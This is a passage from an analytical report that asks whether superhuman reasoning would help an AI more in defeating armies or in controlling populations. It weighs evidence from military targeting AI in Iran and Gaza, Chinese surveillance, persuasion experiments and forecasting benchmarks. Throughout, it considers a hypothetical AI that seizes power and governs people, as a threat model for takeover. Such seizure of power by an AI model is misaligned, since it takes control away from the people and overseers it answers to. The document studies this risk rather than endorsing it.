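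But democracy is only a partial explanation. States of all kinds have lost more often since the First World War, and Lyall and Wilson found only partial support for explanations based on the type of government. The Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan. Vietnam, a one-party state, occupied Cambodia with 180,000 troops for ten years and left it so unstable that the United Nations had to send peacekeepers. Mack, writing while Portugal was still a dictatorship, argued that the cost of its African wars was already dividing the ruling elite. In April 1974, before his article appeared, army officers overthrew the regime, and the colonies soon became independent. Democracies have also lost despite using great brutality, as the French did in Algiers.

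How much the ruler cares about the territory seems to matter more. Russia treated Chechnya as part of itself and fought a second war there after failing in the first. The Soviet Union could give up Afghanistan and survive, at least in the short term. Rulers who can withdraw tend to do so when their losses mount, whether or not they face elections. Brutality may help rulers who intend to stay, but it has often failed to help those who didn't.

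An AI that seized power might have no home to return to and no voters to satisfy. If machines did its fighting, it would lose no human soldiers. People could not expect it to leave because of the expense, and it might care about keeping power as much as they cared about ending its rule. Two of the three sources of resistance would then be much weaker than they were in Iraq. People might still object to being ruled by something that is not human, perhaps more than they object to foreigners, though they might mind less if it gave its orders through officials they knew.

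A more intelligent occupier would still need information and a way to enforce its rules in thousands of places at once. But the United States wanted to leave Iraq almost from the day it arrived, so its failure there is weak evidence about a ruler that never intends to leave.

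## What AI has added to each task so far

Armies and police forces already use AI, so there is some direct evidence of how much it helps with each task, although their systems fall far short of superintelligence.

### Choosing targets in Iran

The United States used AI heavily in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, an analysis by a serving U.S. Air Force officer. They chose targets using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines information from many sources and ranks possible targets. Maven used Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, for additional reasoning. A third system, Anduril's Lattice, combined sensor data to show what was happening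 around American forces.

Commanders say AI made their work far faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said it had helped turn hours or days of work into seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley of Air Force Special Operations Command said warnings about Iranian threats now reached pilots in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes.

Both men have an interest in showing that the systems work, and each was describing one step in a longer process. If choosing a target takes one hour, and arming an aircraft and flying it there takes three, cutting the first step to a second shortens the whole process by only a quarter. Conley's claim seems more likely to matter, because a pilot flying towards a missile battery needs the warning immediately.

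It is also unclear how much slower the campaign would have been without AI. In 2003, American and British aircraft dropped nearly 20,000 guided bombs and missiles on Iraq in about a month without any of these programs. One target can take several bombs, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but air forces could clearly bomb very quickly before Maven existed.

AI may have saved more labour than time. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an Army corps using Maven in exercises could match the output of the 2003 war's targeting staff with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That estimate came from the unit developing the method, but even a much smaller saving would matter to an army short of analysts.

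In Ukraine, jamming often breaks the link between a small drone and its pilot just before the drone reaches its target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that software that steers the drone over that last stretch raises the share of attacks that hit from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. She based this on information from people in Ukraine's military and drone industry, not on a controlled test. The software recognises a vehicle and steers the drone towards it, which takes very little of what this report calls reasoning ability.

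### Mistakes at high speed

On the first day of the Iran war, an American Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A second strike followed about three hours later. The attack killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

Calling this an AI error would require knowing how the school got on the target list. A program could have misread an image, or an analyst could have trusted an old map. Speed makes either mistake harder to catch. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, so 50 teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes to check each one. If software doubles the number of targets and the army adds no checkers, that falls to 36 minutes. Even if only one in 100 approved targets were wrong, a list of 13,000 would contain 130 wrong targets.

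The Washington Institute argues that analysts need to know when to question a machine's recommendation. This is difficult when the machine's main advantage is that it saves them time.

Cooper's and Conley's claims don't cover the Israeli strike that killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, on the same day, so that strike can't be counted among the gains they describe. A head of state also leaves more clues than a man who makes bombs at home, because he has an office, bodyguards and meetings to attend.

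### What became of Iran's government

Within two weeks, the 88 clerics of the Assembly of Experts had chosen Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. President Trump had repeatedly said he wanted to influence the choice, according to Rehman (2026). Rehman's opinion article, *The ‘endurance of the enemy’*, calls the succession the first major blow to the aim of regime change.

The new leader was probably wounded in the strike that killed his father, and at first he governed through written statements that newsreaders read on television (Hindustan Times, *Mojtaba Khamenei signals new Strait of Hormuz phase amid shaky ceasefire*). In August, former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures said that the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the Islamic Republic, might now dominate key decisions (Perry, 2026, *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*). By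 late October the leader was taking a more active part in government (Khatiri, 2026, *Iran at a domestic stalemate*).

The bombing changed who ran Iran, and Trump has called the result "regime change". But officials and experts told the Washington Post in July that the new leaders were younger, more experienced in security work and less willing to compromise. The new leaders had also apparently been executing critics at home. Digi24's *Regimul de la Teheran a supraviețuit războiului și este acum mai experimentat*, a Romanian report on the Post's findings, quotes an Israeli researcher who considers Iran economically weaker but bolder.

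Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire in April, but talks in Islamabad failed to produce a lasting settlement. Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which the Gulf states ship much of their oil, and the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports. In June, Mojtaba Khamenei accepted a memorandum but said that he "held a different view", according to Long War Journal's *Khamenei warily accepts US deal as Tehran eyes rebuilding Hezbollah* (2026). That agreement collapsed in July. In September the two sides discussed reopening the strait and lifting the blockade in stages, but MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) reports that neither wanted to give up its leverage first.

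By early December the war was in its tenth month. The Times of Israel's *‘Break the blockade’* reports that Iranian prices were 85.8 per cent higher than a year earlier, yet Iran still refused to discuss sending its highly enriched uranium abroad or to let UN inspectors into damaged nuclear sites until the war ended. IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reports that Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement and that he was not seeking regime change, though he would be "fine" with it.

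Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than forty days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. But Iran could still disrupt shipping. About two-thirds of the Gulf oil exported in November went through the strait in American-protected convoys, and Iran claimed in early December that three more tankers had hit mines. Schmitt (2026) concludes in *Strategic Attack on Iran* that airpower is "both essential and insufficient".

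Nobody tried to occupy Iran, so the war shows the limits of bombing as a means to political change but is very weak evidence about whether AI would help an outsider govern. It was not a conventional victory either, because Iran's forces still hold the country. If Iran eventually gives in, the blockade will be much of the reason, and a navy could have enforced it without AI.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

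Governments also use AI to watch their own people. In *AI-tocracy*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI helps Chinese police prevent unrest. Among almost three million government purchasing contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, they found about 28,000 in which security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They compared these with 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that the news media reported between 2014 and 2020.

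Police buy more of this technology after unrest, so the places with the most AI may have the most protests even if the AI works. The researchers therefore used the weather rather than simply comparing places. When there were protests elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affected whether people also protested in a given prefecture, usually a city and its surroundings. Police do not control the weather, so the researchers could test whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI.

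With unrest and weather both measured in standard deviations, a common unit for how far something is from its average, the result was roughly

effect of protest-prone weather = 0.92 − 0.23 × *A*

where *A* is how far a prefecture's stock of police AI is above average, in the same unit. The effect is 0.92 in an average prefecture and 0.69 in one with a standard deviation more AI, a fall of a quarter. It fell by about half with a similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together. Cameras alone did not help, which suggests that the software mattered. AI that hospitals, schools and other agencies had bought made no clear difference either, so the result probably does not just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology.

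The police also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs. This is some of the best evidence that AI can lower the number of officers a ruler needs. But the researchers could not assign AI to prefectures at random, and the statistical evidence for the one-quarter figure is only moderately strong.

Chinese police already controlled these cities, so when a program recognised a man in a crowd, officers could go to his home and arrest him. American soldiers in Anbar in 2006 often could not have arrested a man even if they had known his name. Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI adds to the Chinese state's power to coerce, not that it is the main reason for China's political stability.

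### Surveillance in Xinjiang

China's campaign in Xinjiang, a western region with about 25 million people, is a harsher case. From 2016 the authorities there built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flags people for investigation. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the platform and found that the app prompted officers to investigate people who used too much electricity or avoided their neighbours.

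A leaked document shows how police used the flags. In one week in June 2017, the system listed 24,412 suspicious people in southern Xinjiang. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps, which they called education and training, and put another 706 in criminal detention. Very few of these people can have been planning violence. Detaining them would have hurt a government that needed tips from their relatives, but China had enough staff in Xinjiang to depend much less on volunteers.

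That staff was huge. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese policing, counted advertisements for about 100,000 security jobs in Xinjiang in the year from August 2016, or 4 for every 1,000 residents. These jobs were in addition to the existing police, and the government also sent more than a million officials to visit or stay with local families.

The Chinese government says there have been no terrorist attacks in Xinjiang since the campaign began. Control there is very tight, but nobody can separate the effect of the software from that of the mass detention, the new police and the visiting officials. *AI-tocracy* does not settle the question, because its main analysis excludes contracts from regional governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of Xinjiang's security contracts for AI. Xinjiang shows that AI can help a ruler with abundant manpower to control a hostile population,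 but it is poor evidence that AI can replace the manpower.

### Israel's databases and target lists

Israel has used similar tools on people who are not its citizens. In the West Bank, which it has occupied since 1967, soldiers photograph Palestinians with a phone app called Blue Wolf. The app matches each face to a database and shows the soldier a colour indicating whether to let the person pass or detain him. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that cameras at checkpoints in Hebron did the same automatically. Israel also has soldiers throughout the territory and gets help from Palestinian security forces, so the databases are only part of how it controls the population. Despite these measures, new armed groups grew in Jenin and Nablus from 2021.

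After withdrawing its settlers and garrisons from Gaza in 2005, Israel monitored the territory from outside, relying on intercepted calls, informers, drones, and a fence with sensors, cameras and remote-controlled guns. On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, used small drones to knock out cameras and guns and broke through the fence in dozens of places. It killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages.

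The New York Times reported that Israeli officers had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for the attack more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Senior officers believed that Hamas did not want a war. Israel's failure was more in reasoning than in surveillance. A better reasoner might have avoided it, but an AI analyst, like McKiernan's planners in 2003, would still have had to persuade a superior.

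Israel used AI more directly in the war that followed. A program called Gospel recommended buildings to bomb, and another called Lavender scored Palestinians on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its system could produce 100 in a day. Kochavi is not a neutral source, and the targets were not necessarily all useful.

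Six Israeli intelligence officers told the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. They said the army approved its use after checking a sample and finding it was right about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. The officers also said that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that the system is a database for cross-checking information and that analysts examine each target independently.

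These lists helped Israel kill a great many people, including much of Hamas's leadership, but they did not provide a government to replace Hamas. When a ceasefire began in October 2025, Hamas police and gunmen returned within days to the streets of the areas Israeli troops had left. The troops still held about half of Gaza, but most residents of that half had gone. Israel had not tried to set up its own administration for Gazans, so this case is also limited evidence about whether AI could help such an administration govern.

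### Persuasion

If AI could persuade residents to cooperate, a ruler might need fewer cameras and police. The strongest evidence that AI persuades better than people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants in online surveys.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then assigned them at random to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Participants rated the proposal again after their conversations, which had a median length of 14 minutes for those with a persuader. The human persuaders included four world debating champions, and the debaters could choose the topics, prepare for weeks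 and earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion against control group, points | Lead of the AI, points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters lost to the AI even though they had practised against it. Its lead over them disappeared when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Its normal messages averaged 294 words, against 54 for a debater, and contained far more factual claims, so its lead seems to have come mainly from how much information it could deliver. Participants were also bad at telling which claims were false, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

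The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

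Lasting obedience to an armed ruler is much harder to produce. The participants had volunteered, were being paid, and faced no danger for giving away £1. A resident of an occupied town can refuse to talk to the ruler's chatbot, and has reasons to distrust it that participants discussing British policy did not have. He also keeps hearing from neighbours and insurgents after the conversation ends. An AI might persuade a clerk that the insurgents will never return, but the clerk can see whether patrols still pass his house.

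An AI can help a ruler by holding millions of conversations at once and repeating them every week, although nobody yet knows whether repetition makes the effects last. For some purposes, the effects do not need to last. A person who is persuaded for ten minutes may phone in the location of a bomb, which helps the ruler even if the caller regrets it by the next month. No experiment has yet tested whether AI can obtain that kind of help from people who would be in danger for giving it.

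### Prediction

Forecasting is the closest thing to a direct test of reasoning ability here, because every competitor can read the same news. In a forecasting tournament, people or programs give probabilities for future events such as elections and price changes. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

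A program from the British company Mantic finished eighth in a public forecasting tournament in the summer of 2025, ahead of most of the human entrants. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, the institute's continuous test, where lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081. The institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Models have improved since then, so the gap may already be smaller or gone.

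Such questions are usually about public events with plenty of data. A ruler more often needs to know where violence will break out next. Samuel Bazzi and five other researchers tested whether machine learning could predict this, using unusually detailed records from Colombia and Indonesia. Their models were good at identifying places where violence persisted, but poor at predicting new outbreaks or escalation. The models were older and simpler than today's, but much of what sets off a local outbreak may never be recorded.

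Rulers could also try to predict how people will react to a policy. Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford University recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80 per cent of their answers, this score would mean the model matched 68 per cent. Models given only basic facts such as age, sex and politics scored about 71 per cent on the same scale, so the interviews improved the predictions considerably. To use this method, a ruler would need residents to complete the interviews and answer truthfully.

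Simulated surveys can also miss the people a ruler most needs to know about. James Bisbee and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer questions from an American election survey. Its average answers were close to the real ones, but they varied too little from person to person and changed with the wording of the instructions. A government planning a curfew needs to know about the one resident in 50 who would shoot at the soldiers enforcing it, and it can learn very little about him from an accurate average.

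### Comparing the gains

| Gain | Task | Where the figure comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat warnings in seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes | Combat | American commander | Speed of one step |
| 20 targeting staff instead of more than 2,000 | Combat | Army exercises | Labour |
| Drone hits up from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent | Combat | Estimate from interviews in Ukraine | Hits per attack |
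| Effect of protest-prone weather down by a quarter | Control | Beraja and colleagues | Unrest in the news |
| Opinions moved 4.6 points more than by elite debaters | Control | Hackenburg and colleagues | Answers to a survey |

The largest reported effects of AI are in combat, but most of these figures come from people who built, bought or used the systems. AI's effects on controlling populations are better measured, because researchers could use purchasing records and randomised experiments. This difference is partly due to secrecy, since armies rarely publish the data outsiders would need to check their claims. The lack of good measurements in combat therefore doesn't show that AI has done little for armies.

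The two kinds of gain also can't be measured in the same unit. A drone that hits a tank has done part of an army's job, but a survey answer is several steps removed from obedience. Surveillance is closer to the task of controlling a population, and a gain of a quarter, or about half with cameras, is substantial. That gain might be worth more to a police force than faster targeting is to an air force that already has more aircraft than its enemy can shoot down.

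It is too early to conclude from this evidence that AI has helped more with combat than with control. AI has made some steps of fighting much faster and cheaper, but in Iran a stronger side bombed a weaker one, so that case does not show how often AI decides who wins. Police AI has helped rulers who already had officers on every street, and there is no known case in which it let an outside power control a population it could not otherwise have governed.

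## Whether reasoning ability helps less with control than with combat

We cannot tell from the measured gains from AI whether reasoning ability adds more to defeating an army than to controlling a population, so people who believe that it does have to argue from the nature of the two tasks. A ruler sees the results of his policies late and finds them hard to interpret. People change their behaviour once he starts predicting it, much of what he needs to know has never been written down, and he depends on helpers who may lie to him. These problems limit how much intelligence helps a ruler, but generals face limits too, and reasoning ability helps less with control than with combat only if the ruler's limits are tighter.

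### A bottleneck model

Part of any campaign or occupation is thinking, such as drawing up plans and analysing reports. The rest is moving supplies, training recruits and waiting for people to find out whether the ruler keeps his promises. If thinking takes up a share *f* of the time, and a machine does it *s* times faster, the whole task speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out what they gain by speeding up one part of a program. Suppose that thinking is 90 per cent of combat and 40 per cent of control:

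| | *f* | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 0.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| Control | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With these values the premise is clearly true, and even infinitely fast thought would not help a ruler much. But the values are invented, and the result depends on *f*, which nobody has measured for either task. Other plausible values reverse the result. If an air force needs one hour to choose a target and three to reach it, *f* is only 0.25. Officials who spend their days reading reports, interviewing applicants and judging claims might have a much higher *f*. The formula also measures only speed, and a better plan can succeed where a worse one would fail at any speed.

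The formula also assumes that the machine does the job the same way a human would, but a better reasoner may choose a method with a different bottleneck. Suppose a ruler could either garrison every town or negotiate a settlement with every local leader. Garrisons would take humans ten years, 40 per cent of it thinking, and settlements would take them 20 years, 90 per cent of it thinking, so humans would choose garrisons. If thinking were 100 times faster, garrisons would take about six years and settlements just over two, so the machine would negotiate. It would finish 4.6 times as fast as the humans, compared with 1.7 times if it had used garrisons.

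Some countries may not offer such a route. In Anbar, for example, more negotiation would not have supplied the troops that the sheikhs needed.

### Slow feedback and long plans

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) argue that superior reasoning helps most with short-term work. They compare an AI engineer with an AI chief executive. Other people can test the engineer's bridge design before it is built, but nobody can assess the executive's strategy until the company has followed it for years. They expect an AI engineer to be far better than an unaided human one, and an AI executive to have a much smaller advantage, if any.

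One of their reasons is that the world becomes unpredictable at long range, so beyond a certain point extra intelligence doesn't improve predictions. A sophisticated weather model is far better than a rule of thumb for the next few days, but its advantage disappears as the forecast extends further ahead.

Their other reason concerns training. Suppose an AI learns by trial and error and gets a reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a chance *p* of leading to a dead end. The chance that a trial reaches the reward is

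(1 − *p*)^*H*

If *p*, the chance of failure at each step, is 5 per cent, 60 per cent of ten-step trials succeed but only 0.6 per cent of 100-step trials do, so the AI has very little to learn from in the longer trials. A chess program can make up for this by playing millions of games and returning to any position to try another move, but nobody can return a province to the state it was in before a bad decision.

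If Barak and Edelman are right, good reasoning should help more in a war of a few weeks than in an occupation of many years. But their distinction between short-term and long-term tasks does not quite match the one between combat and control. Building an army can take decades, while working out from phone records who bought a detonator takes hours, and policing includes many such short-term tasks.

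AI has improved at prediction since they wrote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the best human forecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time.

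Some forecasters remain doubtful. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench includes questions such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, which have little in common with the novel problems that decision-makers face. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professionals outscored bots in each of four quarterly tests that Metaculus ran up to mid-2025, though one of the gaps was small enough to be chance.

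Barak and Edelman expect every forecaster to hit a ceiling, so matching the best humans does not refute them. The important question is how high that ceiling is. In a 2015 study, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, so greater skill let them see five times as far. A ruler who saw ten months ahead as clearly as his opponents saw two would have a large advantage, although another jump in skill might extend forecasts much less.

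In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Scott Alexander, a writer who follows forecasting closely, roughly estimates how much better than prediction markets AI could become. Suppose a market gives a 50 per cent chance to something that later happens. If AI brings gains like those from earlier advances, he thinks the best possible AI would have given it 54 to 62 per cent. He calls this improvement exciting but not miraculous.

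Rulers also need to predict what would happen if they closed a market or released a prisoner, and these tournaments seldom test such conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that the experts he spoke to think AI is still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

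Developers can partly avoid the wait for feedback by giving an AI only the news available on some past date and asking it to predict what came next. They can then change its instructions and repeat the test, which is impossible with a human who remembers the outcome. However, facts from after the date tend to leak into such tests, and the tests cannot show the results of policies that rulers never tried. A test set in March 2003 could show whether an AI would have foreseen the insurgency, but not what would have happened if Bremer had kept the Iraqi army.

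### Whether politics has more left to find

AISafety.info, an educational website on AI risk, makes an opposing argument. Most people can predict that a grandmaster would beat them at chess, but not which moves he would use. Greater ability gives this kind of advantage only when there are many possible strategies, some of them surprising. Noughts and crosses has so few that a careful player can always avoid losing, even to a much smarter opponent.

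Politics probably has more possible strategies than battle. A general has to bring enough force within range of the enemy before his supplies run out, whereas a ruler can buy off a rival, found a newspaper, change who inherits land, or let an unpopular official take the blame for a tax. If humans have explored less of the range of political strategies, a better reasoner has more to discover there. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay similarly argued that an AI needs only one long-term plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that all such plans fail.

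However, having many options is not enough for reasoning ability to help. A ten-digit combination lock has ten billion settings, but a more intelligent person opens it no faster, because a wrong setting gives no clue to the right one. Skill helps in chess because a good player can tell that a position is promising long before the game ends. Grace (2022) notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that some tasks leave little room for improvement because they are too complex to predict.

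Governing seems to give more feedback than guessing a lock's combination and less than playing chess. A ruler may wait years to learn whether a province is loyal, but he can see within weeks whether shopkeepers are reopening, parents are sending children to school and people are phoning in tips. Someone who read these signs well could abandon a bad policy early. It is therefore plausible that better ways of governing remain to be found, though nobody has shown this.

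### People who react to being predicted

Adam Elkus complains in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that in stories about AI takeover, human selfishness and unreason only help the machine. In practice they also hinder it. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, colluded against the software that managed them in order to push up fares. If a ruler's software flags everyone who buys fertiliser, a bomb-maker can have his cousin buy it for him.

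An opponent can sometimes make reasoning ability useless by acting at random. Suppose a smuggler can use either of two roads and a patrol can watch only one. If he tosses a coin every night to choose, the patrol will meet him half the time, however intelligent its commander is. If insurgents drew lots to decide which of 100 villages to attack, the government would predict the right one 1 per cent of the time, so it would still need guards in all of them.

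Events are harder to forecast when people deliberately keep them unpredictable. Sports leagues, for example, use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched so that people will want to watch. Alexander calculates that good forecasts of matches beat a constant guess of 50 per cent by about 0.04 on the Brier scale, compared with 0.13 for Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions. An ambush is more like a match than an election in this respect, because the insurgents are trying to keep the outcome uncertain.

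Real insurgents seldom act at random, though. They have favourite roads, families to visit and a limited stock of explosives, and a better reasoner may find patterns that they don't know they have. Most residents don't try to be unpredictable, because they have to get to work. A ruler can also change people's incentives, for example by making legal trade pay better than smuggling, so that he no longer needs to guess which road a smuggler will take.

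Enemy soldiers also adapt by hiding, using decoys and changing their codes. Elkus takes his main idea, friction, from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used the word for everything that goes wrong in war. People who react to being predicted therefore limit how much reasoning helps with both combat and control. A ruler may have to deal with more such people, but most are less determined than an army under attack.

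Elkus concedes that his objections do not decisively refute takeover scenarios. One of his doubts, whether a machine could get people to do what it wants, looks weaker than it did in 2023. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI was better than professionals at getting people to do things, though only small favours.

### Knowledge nobody has written down

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners cannot collect the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it is short-lived local facts, such as which ship is about to sail half-empty, and these go out of date or lose their detail before they reach the planners as statistics.

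The political scientist James Scott applied a similar idea to government in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He focused on practical skill that people cannot fully put into words, like a pilot's feel for the currents of one harbour. Officials simplify what they govern so that they can count and tax it, and this may destroy what made it work. German foresters, for example, replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first planting grew well, but later ones did badly, partly because clearing the undergrowth had damaged the soil.

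Scott also describes how Paris taxi drivers protested by obeying every rule in the traffic code, which brought the streets to a standstill. A town might therefore fail to work even if everyone obeyed its ruler's written orders perfectly. The ruler also needs people to use their own judgement on his behalf, and he cannot easily punish them for failing to do so.

Defeating an army takes some local knowledge, but less than controlling a population does. An army brings its own crews, fuel and procedures, and blowing up a bridge takes much less knowledge of a town than keeping its water running.

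Machines may need less of this knowledge than people expect. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company. He used to think that language models would be at a serious disadvantage because they had never lived among people. He now thinks that human forecasters often rely on judgement only because full analysis would take too long. A model can do a week of his research in half an hour, and the company's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. But those results were public, while no document lists which two families in a village stopped speaking last month.

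Many copies of an AI could interview every resident of a province in the same week, which no occupier has ever had the staff to do. They would learn only what people were willing and able to tell them. For the rest, a ruler could follow Hayek's own advice and leave decisions to those who have the knowledge. For example, he could pay a fixed price for delivered grain and let farmers work out how to grow it. He would need to know much less than a central planner, but he would also have to leave people some freedom.

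### Helpers who deceive

Elkus uses Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to show how an isolated planner can be misinformed. Putin needed to know who would fight and who would collaborate, and relied on Russia's secret services to find out. Informants misled spies, spies misled senior officers, and the officers told Putin what he wanted to hear.

Bad news is often lost when it has to pass through several people. If a report goes through six people, and each passes on bad news 80 per cent of the time, the news reaches the top only 26 per cent of the time. Putting a more intelligent person at the top does not change that figure, though that person may notice how little bad news arrives.

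Copies of an AI could replace most of the people in the reporting chain. If they read every district's reports directly, bad news would pass through one person instead of six, and would get through 80 per cent of the time. The original informant could still lie, and copies that share a blind spot would all make the same mistake. But the copies would have no career to protect and no reason to flatter a superior, unless their makers had accidentally trained them to please.

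Here the AI's advantage comes from both how much work it can do and how well it thinks. Grace argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how much AI systems can do in total. Building the first atomic bomb took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the century's most brilliant mathematicians. She writes that AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

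Extra workers may help a ruler more than a general, because a ruler has thousands of places that need attention at once. In the bottleneck model, suppose copies took over half of the governing work that is not pure thinking and sped it up as much as the thinking. Then *f* would rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and the speed-up from 1.7 to about 3.3.

Deceit also ruins military plans. Putin's false beliefs contributed to his army's military defeat at Kyiv. But a general can check some reports with his own drones and scouts, while a ruler who wants to know whom people will obey usually has to rely on what others tell him.

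### Intelligence and power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that arguments about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. Modern people have roughly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which an AI would be more intelligent than people using AI.

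They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially in teams, at two tasks that bear on governing, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do either task, and that humans are already close to that limit.

The results of 2026 seem to weaken the forecasting prediction, though matching the best humans and winning one tournament does not yet show clear superiority. The persuasion prediction has hardly been tested. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an experiment in which an AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. The same objection applies to the donations in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

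*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A chatbot may have contributed to these acts, but very large numbers of people talk to chatbots, and a few of them are extremely vulnerable. A ruler, however, needs to persuade particular people, such as the chief of police.

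The same reply works better as an objection to the claim about people who use AI. If "human plus AI" counts as a single unit, any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the human. In chess, teams of humans and computers beat the best computers for some years, but by about 2013 the humans no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case in which speed matters, but speed does not explain AI's success at predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had stalled at about 40 per cent before the program AlphaFold reached about 90.

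People who resist an AI ruler might have good AI of their own, which would reduce the ruler's advantage. But an enemy army would have good AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their essay gives no reason to think that intelligence helps more in combat than in government.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives more support to the premise. His *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make large numbers of people work together. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, whatever his skill at abstract reasoning. A ruler needs much less force if the population considers him legitimate, whereas a general does not need legitimacy among the enemy's soldiers.

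One of Patel's readers replied that a single AI is already a large group, because it can copy itself and its copies can share what they learn. The copies would give the AI a workforce that trusts it, but the residents would still have to decide whether to accept its rule.

### What differences between people can show

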